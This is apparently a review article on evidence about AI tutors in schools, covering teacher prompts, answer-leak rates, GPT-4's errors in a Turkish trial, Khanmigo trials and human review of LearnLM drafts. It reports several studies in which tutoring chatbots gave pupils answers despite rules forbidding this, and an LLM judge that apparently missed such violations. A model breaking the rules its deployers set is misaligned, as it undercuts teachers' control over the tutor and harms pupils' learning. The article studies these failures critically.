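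Schoolteachers have noticed similar problems. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied 878 pupils in grades 6 to 12 in Washington state for *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue*. (The lead researcher is a different Liu.) Sixteen teachers wrote their own instructions for a classroom chatbot, which ran on models such as GPT-4o in spring 2025. In interviews, teachers said some pupils lost interest when replies were long or contained several follow-up questions.

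The Washington conversations mostly stayed on topic, but pupils often showed less demanding thinking than the teacher wanted. An LLM judge rated 71.0% of the conversations as fully on track and 0.5% as clearly off track. In 37.7% of conversations, it rated the pupil's most demanding thinking below the level the teacher had aimed for, on a four-level scale from recalling facts to extended investigation. For example, a pupil might summarise a text when the teacher wanted an argument based on evidence.

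Pupils came about a fifth of a level closer to the intended level when the teacher specified in the prompt what would count as finished, such as two discussion points backed by evidence. The study didn't assign prompts at random, so teachers who specified this clearly may have differed in other ways, but adding it to a prompt takes little effort.

### Adding instructions to get instructions followed

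Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six most common failures in *EduWild* with a "harness", a set of extra instructions that leaves the teacher's prompt unchanged.

Before a conversation starts, the model reads the teacher's prompt and lists what the learner has to do, quoting the prompt to support each item. Software checks that each quotation is exact. The chatbot then opens with a sentence or two about its role. For each later reply, the model receives the teacher's prompt, the list, the conversation so far and six short sets of instructions, one for each failure. One set limits each reply to one new question or small task. Another suggests 180 to 300 words for broad questions, which would still be long for a young child.

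To test the harness, the researchers recruited 200 American college students through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each student used one of the ten most popular chatbots, and chance decided whether it came with the harness. These are the shares of conversations with each failure, counting every chatbot equally:

| Failure | Original | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a required step | 43.9% | 32.2% |
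| Too much information | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Did something forbidden | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.3% | 2.1% |
| No explanation of role and scope | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Average number of these failures per conversation | 1.406 | 0.489 |

The average failure rate fell by 65.2%, and nearly two thirds of that improvement came from reducing the two kinds of overload. Skipped steps, the most common failure, had the smallest relative reduction, and the true reduction could be from 1.5 to 21.7 percentage points. Limiting a reply to one question is a simple rule that applies every time, whereas following a teacher's workflow requires the model to work out which steps the student has already done and which should come next.

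The same judge scored this test, and the harness instructed the chatbots to avoid the failures the judge was checking for. The fall in overload is too large to dismiss for that reason, but other readers might see a smaller improvement. The drop in incorrect content may also have a downside. The published version of the harness gives the model the names of the teacher's attached files but not their contents, and instructs it to admit what it can't confirm. Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about a syllabus, where a reply such as "I can't confirm the due date" is accurate but doesn't help a student who needs the date.

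The participants were also role-playing. Each was paid $3, with a possible bonus, to read a card describing a student and then chat as that student for at least three minutes. With no homework due, they had less reason to demand an answer or give up than a real student would. The researchers counted failures in the conversations and did not test what anyone learned.

Chatbots gave the full solution too early in 6.0% of the original conversations and 9.8% of those with the harness, which didn't target this failure. With 100 people in each group, the increase could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues still suspect a trade-off, because too much hinting, which they coded as over-scaffolding, fell from 17.5% to 0.8%. A model told to ask less and keep things short may give the student the answer instead.

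### Tutors that give the answer anyway

Teachers and developers often tell AI tutors not to give answers. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reproduces the system prompt for a maths tutor in British secondary schools, which includes the line "Do not give the student the answer." In the Washington classrooms, this was the most common prohibition in the teachers' prompts, but only about a fifth of the prompts included it.

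The rule helped there, but it didn't always work. The chatbot gave a final answer or solution in 7.7% of conversations where the teacher had forbidden direct answers, compared with 16.2% where the teacher hadn't. The developer's system prompt discouraged direct answers in every conversation, so 16.2% isn't the rate with no rule at all. Teachers knew about this prompt, and those who repeated the rule anyway may also have set different kinds of task, so the repetition may not explain the whole difference.

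Pupils who asked outright for the answer got it in 26.1% of their conversations, compared with 12.5% of the others. A request such as "can you just tell me" is recent and direct, while the rule against answering comes much earlier, in the system prompt, so the model may follow the request instead. But pupils who ask have often been stuck the longest. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that the chatbot typically gave answers only after a long series of hints, by which point a human teacher might well have done the same.

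The Washington study also shows how an AI judge can miss broken rules. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was given instructions that defined a violation as giving content that the teacher's prompt prohibited, and the study reports "explicit safeguard violation" at 0.0%. But the published percentages imply that about 260 conversations had the teacher's rule against direct answers, and that around 20 of those contained a direct answer. The judge may not have counted answers that came after many hints.

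One researcher checked the judge by labelling 50 conversations, and agreed with it 87% of the time on a group of codes that included violations. This doesn't show that the judge can detect violations, because a sample of 50 would contain very few, and a judge that never reported any could still score well. A better check would deliberately include conversations in which the tutor had given the answer away.

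Rates from different studies are hard to compare because researchers define giving away the answer differently. *EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, has one of the strictest definitions. If the question is 2 × 12, a tutor that says "20 + 4" has leaked the answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) used software that searched each hint for the exact answer, so "20 + 4" would have passed. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) looked only at the tutor's last reply to cybersecurity students.

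| Study | What counted | Learners | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (*EduWild*) | Full solution before the student had tried, when the teacher wanted guided help | Adults | 8.6% of conversations |
| Liu, Sun and colleagues | A final answer or solution anywhere in the conversation | Grades 6 to 12 | 7.7% with the teacher's rule, 16.2% without |
| *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* | A solution in the tutor's last reply | Cybersecurity students | 14.5% of 379 conversations |
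| *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions* | The exact answer in a hint | Simulated pupils | Up to about 8% with a small model and 2% with a large one |

The *EduWild* figure depends heavily on one chatbot. A physics tutor for community college students gave early solutions in about 54% of its 113 conversations, or roughly 61 of the collection's 77 cases. Most of the other chatbots rarely or never did this. A school choosing a tutor would therefore learn more from testing the tutor it is considering than from an average across chatbots.

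The kind of task matters too. A maths answer may be a single number, which a chatbot can give away in one reply much more easily than a whole Scratch program, as the German voice tutor's clean record suggests.

### Keeping the answer from the tutor

Developers can also limit the information the model receives. Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the nonprofit Khan Academy, has a separate "math agent" that checks calculations before the tutor replies. The agent used to solve the rest of the problem too, so the tutor received the solution along with the check. When Khan Academy restricted the agent to the work the pupil had already done, the tutor gave away the answer half as often, and its maths stayed as accurate.

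This approach is sensible because a model is less likely to reveal a number it hasn't received. The tutor could still solve an easy problem itself, which may be why the leaks didn't stop altogether. Khan Academy doesn't give the starting rate, so the change could have been from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

Khanmigo's measure is also narrower than most. In *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026), an LLM judge counts only final answers Khanmigo gives before the pupil submits an attempt. Explaining the solution afterwards doesn't count, which seems right for practice exercises, because a pupil who has tried and failed often needs to see how the problem works.

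A tutor can also have the solution and withhold it. In *Students' Feedback Requests and Interactions with the SCRIPT Chatbot* (2025), Scholl and Kiesler put a model solution in the system prompt of a programming tutor that ran on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. They instructed the tutor to give hints, partial templates and unrelated examples, but no complete code. In conversations with 136 university students, the tutor kept to these limits, and 75% of its replies matched the type of help the student had asked for. The rule may have been easier to follow than a bare "do not give the answer" because the tutor was allowed to give other useful help.

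Even a tutor that never gives pupils the answer can't stop them from looking for it elsewhere. Teachers in Washington described pupils who couldn't get an answer from the classroom chatbot and pasted one in from another source, such as ChatGPT.

Estonian schools may soon provide much more evidence. The Irish Examiner's *Oireachtas committee hears how Estonian schools use AI app* reports that the country's national AI programme reached 99% of upper secondary schools in its first year. A column in Jewish World Review reports that Jaan Aru, a computer scientist at the University of Tartu, and his colleagues are analysing anonymised transcripts to see how often the chatbot gives pupils answers. The programme's organisers have not yet extended it to primary schools because they are waiting for a study of its effects.

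## Wrong answers from a maths tutor, and what pupils learned

A pupil may still learn something when a chatbot breaks the teacher's rule and gives the answer away. Checking this requires an unaided test, which pupils sit without the AI, and a comparison group that practised without it. A trial in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 had both. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, describes the trial in detail. The journal PNAS published the study in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, with the same main results.

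### Three ways to practise

The trial involved nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11, across about 50 classes. The main analysis covers 839 of them. It leaves out pupils in honours classes, which the school didn't fill at random, and pupils who hadn't completed a survey. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths.

In each session, the teacher went over a topic on the board, and pupils worked through practice problems and then sat an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem tested much the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both practice and exam counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to take the exam seriously, but also to get the practice answers any way they could.

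Classes were randomly assigned to groups that differed only in how pupils practised. One group worked from textbooks and notes. Another also had laptops with a plain chatbot, "GPT Base", running on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its system prompt contained the problem and told the model to tutor the pupil, but also to "follow the student's instructions carefully", so a pupil who asked for the answer usually got one.

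The remaining classes had "GPT Tutor", the same model with a much longer system prompt. For each problem, teachers had supplied the correct solution, common mistakes and advice on how to respond. The prompt included an instruction to give hints and never the full solution.

One 11th-grade problem was to find the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor's prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, the four steps to reach it, and a warning that pupils might take the slope to be 2 when it is 2/3. It also included a mistaken statement that the pupil was studying logic, apparently left over from another lesson.

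### Better practice, worse exams

| Group | Practice score | Unaided exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Chatbot with teachers' hints | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The chatbot scores are estimates adjusted for pupils' earlier grades, teachers and graders. Compared with books and notes, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and made almost no difference to exam scores.

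The plain chatbot probably did cause harm, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The margin of error runs from a drop of about 3% to about 30%. A simpler comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, put the drop at 3.5 percentage points, or about 11%, rather than 5.4.

The teachers' hints prevented this loss but didn't produce a gain. Pupils who had the hints scored more than twice as well in practice as pupils who worked from a textbook, but no better in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much the pupils had learned.

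Pupils also misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less or done worse, and those with hints overestimated how well they had done in the exam. When Bastani and colleagues asked how much exam time pupils would give up to have the AI's help, the plain chatbot group offered about two minutes more than the textbook group, and the group with hints offered nearly four minutes more.

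Pupils sat the exam straight after practice, so the trial didn't measure what they remembered a month later. The trial also took place in only one school, and the problems were hard enough that the textbook group scored only about a third of the marks.

### How often the plain chatbot was wrong

To measure the chatbot's accuracy, the researchers sent the message "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, starting a new conversation each time. GPT-4 answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of its answers it made a logical error, which means that at least part of the method was wrong. In another 8% the method was right but a calculation was not. (The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.)

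In the line problem, using a slope of 2 would be a logical error, while finding the right slope but then writing 12 instead of 13 would be an arithmetic error.

The 51% doesn't measure how often pupils saw something false. The test used a single wording, which represented 31% of the pupils' opening messages, and many other pupils just pasted in the question. The researchers didn't report an error rate for the real conversations.

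A few of the problems may also have made GPT-4 look worse than it was. One puzzle gives three conditions about basketball players A, B and C and asks who will play. The conditions rule out B but leave open whether A and C play, so even perfect reasoning could not have given a definite line-up. But one ambiguous question out of 57 hardly affects the overall rate, and GPT-4 in 2023 was well known for mistakes like these.

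### False answers or free answers?

A chatbot can teach a pupil a wrong method by giving a wrong answer, and any answer it gives, even a correct one, can let the pupil skip the thinking that practice is for. The plain chatbot could do both kinds of harm. The version with hints guarded against both, because it had the correct solution and withheld it. Comparing the two chatbots therefore can't show which harm lowered the exam scores. Separating them would require a fourth group, whose chatbot had the correct solutions and gave them on request.

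Without such a group, Bastani and colleagues compared problems. If false explanations did the damage, pupils should have done worst on exam problems whose practice counterparts GPT-4 usually got wrong. Let *L* be the share of its answers to a practice problem with a logical error, and *A* the share with an arithmetic error. The estimated effects of the plain chatbot, in percentage points, were:

change in practice score = 36.2 − 44.8*L* − 49.2*A*

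change in exam score = −3.5 − 2.9*L* − 9.9*A*

The chatbot's errors clearly lowered pupils' practice scores. If every answer had contained a logical error, the estimated extra loss in the exam would have been 2.9 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers conclude that most of the harm came from pupils using the chatbot as a "crutch". Pupils who copy an answer without reading the working can't learn a wrong method from it.

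Arithmetic and logical errors in the tutor's solutions lowered pupils' practice scores by similar amounts, which suggests that pupils weren't following the solutions. Pupils of this age know arithmetic fairly well, so if they had been following, they should have caught more of the arithmetic errors than the logical ones.

In the first session, 67% of pupils' opening messages to the plain chatbot either pasted in the question or asked for the answer, and in the fourth session 62% still did. With the hint version, the most common opening by the fourth session was the pupil's own attempt at an answer (24%), followed by a request for help (22%). Pupils also spent about two minutes longer per session with the hint version, on top of an average of 15.5 minutes.

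The researchers are probably right that copying mattered most, but the comparison of problems is weaker evidence than it looks. With GPT-4's average error rates, the exam equation gives:

−3.5 − (2.9 × 0.42) − (9.9 × 0.08) = −5.5

This almost exactly matches the observed drop. On the study's own best estimates, 3.5 of the 5.5 points would remain if the chatbot never made a mistake, and about 2 come from errors. Wrong answers therefore account for roughly a third of the harm, more than the conclusion suggests.

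None of these estimates is precise. The estimated loss of 3.5 points isn't statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 1.8, so the data don't rule out that an accurate chatbot would have done no harm. At their average rate, logical errors could have lowered pupils' scores by as much as 4.5 points or not at all.

Pupils with the hint version never saw the plain chatbot's answers, so its error rates should have made no difference to them. Yet in the same analysis they lost an estimated 8.6 exam points on problems where the plain chatbot always made logical errors, and gained 9.5 where it always made arithmetic errors. Both estimates are uncertain, but the loss is larger than the 2.9 points lost by pupils who did see the plain chatbot's errors. The error rates probably reflect some other difference between the problems, such as their topic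 or how closely the exam version resembled the practice version. This makes it hard to tell whether the errors affected the exam results.

The messages are better evidence of copying, but they aren't conclusive either. Some pupils who pasted in a question may have wanted an explanation and read it carefully. An arithmetic slip in the middle of a long solution can be hard to spot, even for someone who could do the sum.

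The effect of errors on practice scores is much clearer. On a problem that GPT-4 always got right, the plain chatbot would have raised the practice score by 36.2 points, about as much as the version with hints. Errors took away more than 60% of that gain. A more accurate chatbot would therefore have raised practice scores, but if copying was the main problem, it would not have helped much in the exam. It might even have led to more copying, because pupils have less reason to try a problem themselves when the chatbot is always right.

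### Fewer wrong answers, and why some remain

GPT-4 is now several generations old. Today's leading models make far fewer mistakes on school problems like these, and tutors built on newer models have become much more reliable too. Eedi, a British maths learning company, counted five messages with incorrect maths in more than 3,000 conversations. This isn't directly comparable with GPT-4's rate of about 49%, because a tutor that asks questions states fewer answers that could be wrong, but the different counting methods can't explain the whole gap.

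AI maths teaching was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on December 1, 2026. Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that the AI tool in the study struggled to give high-quality feedback.

Most of Eedi's five errors came from misread images. For instance, the AI would say that a pupil had chosen answer A when the pupil had chosen B. Better calculation doesn't help much with this kind of error, because even a correct explanation of the maths can mislead the pupil if it addresses an answer they didn't choose.

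A solution can also reach the correct answer despite a faulty step. Zhang and Graf (2025), in *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models*, therefore looked for errors in individual steps as well as final answers. They tested GPT-4o, o1 and two DeepSeek models, all now superseded, on arithmetic, algebra and number theory. Steps matter more in teaching than in most other uses because pupils are supposed to reuse the method on other problems.

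Models also guess when they don't know, partly because many tests reward guessing. Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and deducts *c* marks for a wrong answer. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns, on average:

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero whenever *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). If wrong answers lose no marks, any guess is worth making. If they lose three marks each, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. A developer who selects models by their scores on tests that don't penalise wrong answers will tend to choose one that guesses.

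For a set exercise, the simplest protection against wrong answers is to give the model the correct solution, as the teachers in Turkey did. Khan Academy instead keeps the solution from Khanmigo. Which approach is better probably depends on the model, because a more capable one can check a pupil's step without the solution. Neither approach helps much when pupils ask their own questions, because nobody has written solutions to those in advance.

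### When pupils stop asking

If giving pupils answers harms their learning, a tutor that withholds answers should help. Later studies suggest that this is not enough, because pupils also have to want to use the tutor.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year randomised trial of the AI tutor Khanmigo in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where pupils could use it during daily remedial maths sessions. Nearly all (96%) tried it at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

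Pupils' gains with Khanmigo were small, at 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year on standardised tests. A standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores are spread. A gain of 0.08 would move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 53% of classmates. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) cites these results alongside gains of about 0.10 for Khan Academy practice without generative AI and 0.32 for human tutoring. The 0.10 and 0.32 figures come from other studies with other pupils, so small differences mean little, but the gap between Khanmigo and human tutors is large.

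Pupils largely stopped using the tutor when it withheld answers, according to a summary of the draft paper by Oreopoulos and Low. This is a drawback of the rule "do not give the answer". Pupils in the Turkish trial were also free to ignore the hint version, but they had a laptop with nothing else to open, two adults in the room and a mark for their practice. In ordinary lessons, a pupil who finds the tutor tiresome can guess, wait for the teacher or skip the problem.

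Khanmigo's developers found a similar trade-off when they restricted its maths-checking agent, mainly to speed up replies. In a live experiment described in *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, the tutor gave away the final answer 85.5% less often, but pupils' cognitive engagement, as the paper measures it, fell by 18%.

A tutor could also step in without waiting for pupils to ask. Asher and colleagues tested this with 400 American adults, average age about 40, who had just failed a question about fencing a field. They then worked through three similar problems. In one, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate, and the answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. After each attempt, people got one of four kinds of feedback, decided by chance:

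- the correct equation alone
- the correct equation with a standard explanation
- the same, plus an AI explanation of the person's own mistake
- a conversation with an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and withheld the answer

The tutor ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. People corrected 64% of their errors while talking with it, and later scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than the two explanation groups on questions like those they had practised. The researchers had predicted no benefit. The conversations took nearly twice as long, so some of the gain may have come from the extra time. People also found the session more interesting and less frustrating.

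Neither the standard nor the personal explanations reliably beat seeing the correct answer alone, so a correct answer can be useful feedback once a learner has tried the problem. The Turkish pupils with the plain chatbot could get the answer before trying anything, which may be what made it harmful. It is unclear whether children would respond to the guiding questions as patiently as adults paid to take part.

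Pupils use some tutors more willingly. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports on Goblins, a maths practice site that a district in Arizona offered to 6,000 middle-school pupils in 2025–26. Pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher, and half of them solved at least two problems a week. That half scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in the end-of-year test than similar pupils who used the site less. The study didn't assign use at random, so the higher scorers may have been keener pupils.

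### A human tutor for comparison

A University of Cambridge study compared Khanmigo with human teachers. Researchers recruited 16- to 18-year-olds at one English sixth form and randomly assigned them to Khanmigo, one-to-one tutoring by a teacher, or a web search engine with its AI features turned off. The pupils worked on difficult maths problems in two 20-minute rounds. Both Khanmigo and the teachers gave prompts rather than direct answers. The press reported the results in December 2026, and Eastmoney's *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a Chinese report from the Xinhua news agency, gives most of the figures.

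Pupils with a teacher solved the most problems and reported the largest drop in perceived difficulty between the two rounds. Pupils with Khanmigo reported significantly more effort in the second round than those with a teacher. This could mean the AI kept them trying, as the lead researcher suggests, or that they had to work harder because the help was worse.

Afterwards, 19.2% of the Khanmigo group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of those with a teacher and 32% of those with web search. The groups were small. The percentages match 10 of 52 pupils, 3 of 52 and 16 of 50, and these group sizes add up to the 154 questionnaires analysed, so the difference between Khanmigo and a teacher is seven pupils. The three groups didn't differ significantly in their willingness to take on hard problems later.

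The study focused on how pupils worked. The University of Cambridge's *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025), which appears to describe the same experiment, lists effort, perseverance, resilience and challenge-seeking as the behaviours of interest. The published results count problems that pupils solved with help available, so they don't measure how much the pupils could do alone. In Turkey, pupils' results with help and their results without it moved in opposite directions.

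### Access to a chatbot and exposure to errors

These studies measured what happened when learners had a particular tool, with whatever mistakes it made. None of them assigned some pupils to an accurate AI and others to an inaccurate one.

| Study | Learners | What differed between groups | Test without AI | Evidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Grades 9 to 11 | Plain chatbot, chatbot with hints, or books | Yes, straight after practice | Indirect, from comparing problems |
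| Oreopoulos and Low | Middle school | Access to Khanmigo | Yes, standardised tests | None |
| University of Cambridge | Ages 16 to 18 | Khanmigo, a teacher or web search | None reported | None |
| Asher and colleagues | Adults | Four kinds of feedback | Yes | None, since the AI tutor had the correct answer |
| Barshay (on Goblins) | Middle school | Amount of use, not assigned at random | Yes, end-of-year test | None |

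The Khanmigo trial is an especially poor guide to how a tutor's mistakes affect learning. When pupils rarely talk to a tutor, it can be wrong quite often without much effect on their test scores, so the small average gain doesn't show whether its mistakes held pupils back.

In a direct test, researchers would add errors on purpose and correct them before pupils went home. Some studies have planted errors to see whether learners notice them. Researchers would also need to test pupils without help and compare them with a group that saw correct answers to measure the effect on learning.

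The wider evidence is growing quickly from a low base. In a review published in November 2026, Stanford's AI Hub for Education counted 52 papers on AI in education that can show cause and effect, through random assignment or a similar comparison. That was up from 20 in March, and the total includes studies of tools for teachers. Five of the new studies of tools for pupils took place in American schools; the March review included none from there.

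Stanford's reviewers warn against treating the findings as broadly true of American schools. The new papers appeared by June 2026, so the review came too early to include the Goblins and Cambridge results. Cambridge University Press & Assessment researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking", Tes reports. The British government plans to offer these tutors to disadvantaged pupils.

### The English trials in 2027

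The Education Endowment Foundation's three planned trials should fill some of these gaps. They focus on "cognitive offloading", or handing thinking over to the AI.

The research company Verian will give Year 9 pupils, aged 13 and 14, Gemini's Guided Learning mode for their maths homework. Verian will compare them over six weeks with pupils who have the usual homework support, then test both groups in class. The trial needs up to 51 schools. Homework is a demanding setting because pupils could switch, unobserved, to another chatbot that gives the answer.

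A trial planned by the Behavioural Insights Team is closer in design to the Turkish one. Year 10 pupils in up to 63 schools will revise science with a guided mode of Microsoft Copilot or Gemini, with the standard mode, or without AI, then take an unaided test one or two weeks later. The delay is an improvement, because a pupil can do well straight after practice and forget most of the material within days. The trial should also show whether guided modes still protect learning now that the standard chatbot is right far more often than GPT-4 was.

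The University of Leeds will work with University College London and the National Centre for Social Research on Year 9 biology in up to 20 schools. They will compare learning with and without AI, test pupils again around three weeks later, and examine how well pupils judge when to hand a task to AI.

All three measure the effect of access, and the announcement doesn't mention plans to vary how accurate the AI is. The researchers could still learn something about errors if they saved the conversations and marked what the AI got wrong. They would then face the same difficulty as in Turkey, because the questions an AI gets wrong are rarely random. With more accurate models, they would also have far fewer errors to study.

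## Human tutors who check the AI's messages before pupils see them

One way to protect pupils from an AI tutor's mistakes is to have a person read every message before they see it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a seven-week trial of this approach, which Google and Eedi ran in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools.

The AI was LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Newer Gemini models have since replaced it. LearnLM drafted messages, and 17 qualified teachers working as online tutors approved, edited or replaced each one.

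Pupils answered Eedi's multiple-choice maths questions in their usual lessons. Researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to get a pre-written hint after a wrong answer and the other 74 to get a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, they also randomly assigned the tutor either to write the messages alone or to check LearnLM's drafts. Pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but couldn't see which kind of chat they were in.

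Google made the model and Eedi runs the platform, so both had an interest in a good result, and their own staff led the research. But they published enough detail, including every factual error they found, for outsiders to check many of their claims.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unchanged and altered only one or two characters in about 73 more, usually to remove an emoji. Together these make up 76.4% of the drafts.

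Eedi's press release gives 82.3% for the same measure, which looks like an arithmetic mistake. One-character changes were 5.5% of the edits and two-character changes were 2.4%. Adding these to 74.4% gives 82.3%, but the two smaller percentages are shares of the 926 edited messages, not of all 3,617.

| Main reason for the edit | Share of edits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 44.3% | LearnLM asked a pupil with the right answer to explain it. The tutor gave the explanation instead. |
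| Clarity | 33.6% | A question about subtracting 0 from 20 became "So how many students are in the class?" |
| Tone | 19.5% | "Okay" became "Great". |

Tutors described pupils who had solved the problem and wanted to leave while LearnLM kept asking them why. This was partly because the system prompt allowed the model to "dig deeper" in case the pupil had guessed, even though it also instructed the model to end the chat once the pupil had the answer. The prompt also called for "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors spent time deleting.

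After the trial, tutors and researchers checked the edited drafts for mistakes. They found nothing harmful, but they did find the five factual errors in Eedi's count. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 instead of 3. Another contained the Chinese characters for "triangle". The other three got details of the exchange wrong, such as giving option D as "Certain" when it was "Impossible".

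Eedi's *AI in Education #7* reports these five errors in more than 3,000 conversations, but 3,617 was the number of messages. The main analysis covers 467 conversations with LearnLM. Five errors in 467 conversations would be about one in 93, and the true rate may be a little lower because pupils could also request extra conversations.

### What an approval rate hides

An approval rate measures how often a reviewer was willing to send a draft. It depends on both the quality of the drafts and how closely the reviewer reads them. A tired tutor who approved everything would raise the rate to 100%, even if the messages were no better.

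The error count has a related weakness, because the search covered only drafts that tutors had changed. If a tutor passed a fluent mistake, it went to the pupil and counted as an approval. Suppose tutors caught a fraction *d* of the errors, and the five are the ones they caught:

errors that reached pupils = 5 × (1 − *d*) / *d*

If tutors caught 90% of errors, at most one reached pupils. If they caught half, five did. If they caught only a tenth, 45 did, and about 1.4% of all drafts were wrong, ten times the published rate of 0.1%. Experienced maths teachers probably caught far more than a tenth of the errors in school questions, but the trial didn't measure their detection rate. A second tutor could have checked this by rereading a random sample of the approved messages. The finding of no harmful content is more convincing, because an alarming message is easier to notice than a wrong number.

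A small edit can also correct a serious mistake. Changing the highest common factor from 2 to 3 took one character, so the draft counts among the 76.4% that tutors supposedly approved with little or no change.

Most of the drafts that tutors rewrote had no factual errors. Tutors changed about 410 for pace, roughly 80 for every factual error. Asking a pupil to explain a correct answer introduces no error, but it can be bad teaching if the pupil has had enough. Checking each statement for accuracy would also miss the problem that a reader raised in a comment under Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*. The reader criticised another printed exchange, in which the tutor had the pupil count squares and then supplied the ratio without explaining what a ratio is.

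Some of the tutors' edits may not have been improvements. Bibi Groot, who led the research at Eedi, suspects that LearnLM's questions helped pupils by making them examine their own reasoning, while human tutors tended to find the misconception and correct it quickly. If she is right, some of the edits for pace removed useful questions. Other edits probably kept frustrated pupils from giving up.

### How the pupils did

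| Correct answers after a mistake | Hint | Tutor alone | Tutor checking LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| At least one later question on the same topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Chats with a tutor clearly beat hints on the first two measures, but the comparison somewhat favours the tutors. The researchers counted cancelled chats as hints, and pupils who cancel may be less willing to work.

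The last measure matters most because pupils answered that question without help. LearnLM with a tutor did 5.5 percentage points better than a tutor alone, but the true difference could be anything from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Google and Eedi estimated a 93.6% chance that it was better. That estimate may be too high because the comparison uses 704 results from at most 74 pupils, and the published analysis adjusts for pupils' earlier performance but doesn't appear to allow for repeated results from the same pupil.

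Eedi's press release describes the AI as doubling the human tutor's impact, but that ratio means very little because the human tutor's gain could plausibly be zero. The gain over a hint was about 10 points with the AI and 4.5 points with the human tutor alone. Both were measured with only a single question on the same day.

### Eleven seconds per message

Google and Eedi estimated how much work it takes to check the AI's messages in a small simulation after the trial. Six tutors worked as usual while six others played pupils and opened a new chat every minute. Each run ended when the tutor pressed a help button or left someone waiting for more than a minute.

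| | Tutor alone | Tutor checking LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils at once | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| Length of a chat | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Chats per hour | 35 | 41 |
| Cost per chat | £1.00 | £0.86 |

Tutors could handle about 50% more pupils at once with LearnLM, but each chat took longer, so they got through only 16% more chats in an hour. Dividing the length of a chat by the number of pupils gives the tutor's time for each one:

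306 seconds ÷ 3.5 = 87 seconds

A typical chat had about eight turns. If each turn needed one draft, the tutor had 11 seconds per draft. The published computing cost is more consistent with about five drafts per chat, which would allow 17 seconds each. In that time the tutor has to read the pupil's message and the draft, decide whether the draft is true and well timed, and rewrite about one draft in four. A tutor could spot an emoji in that time but could not check much algebra.

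Tutors in the simulation reached the point of overload at 3.5 pupils each, so a school would have to plan for fewer. Adults played the pupils, and they may have been more patient or easier to understand than real pupils.

In the trial, 74 pupils had 971 chats over seven weeks, with one lesson a week on Eedi, or about 1.9 chats per pupil per lesson. At that rate, a class of 30 would have about 56 chats in an hour. Checking LearnLM's messages would take 1.4 tutors and cost about £48, compared with £56 for tutors writing everything themselves. These are rough estimates, and they leave out any time that tutors spend waiting for a pupil to need them.

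Nearly all of the cost of each chat is the tutor's pay. LearnLM accounts for less than half a penny per chat, so a company that dropped the human check would save more than 99%. Keeping the tutor and adding AI saves only 14%.

### Checking before the lesson

Checking takes much less time per pupil when many pupils use the same material. *Should there be a teacher in-the-loop?* (Walkington, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes seven American maths teachers who used ChatGPT, running on the now outdated GPT-4o, to rewrite problems around the interests of their 521 seventh-graders. The teachers produced 143 problems, each taking about four minutes and four prompts on average.

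Each teacher had about 74 pupils, so spending four minutes on one version of a problem comes to roughly three seconds per pupil, or six if pupils choose between two versions. A checked chat takes 87 seconds for one pupil. Even so, the researchers soon found that writing four versions of every problem, as they had hoped to do, would take too long. A ten-problem assignment needs about 40 minutes for each new version.

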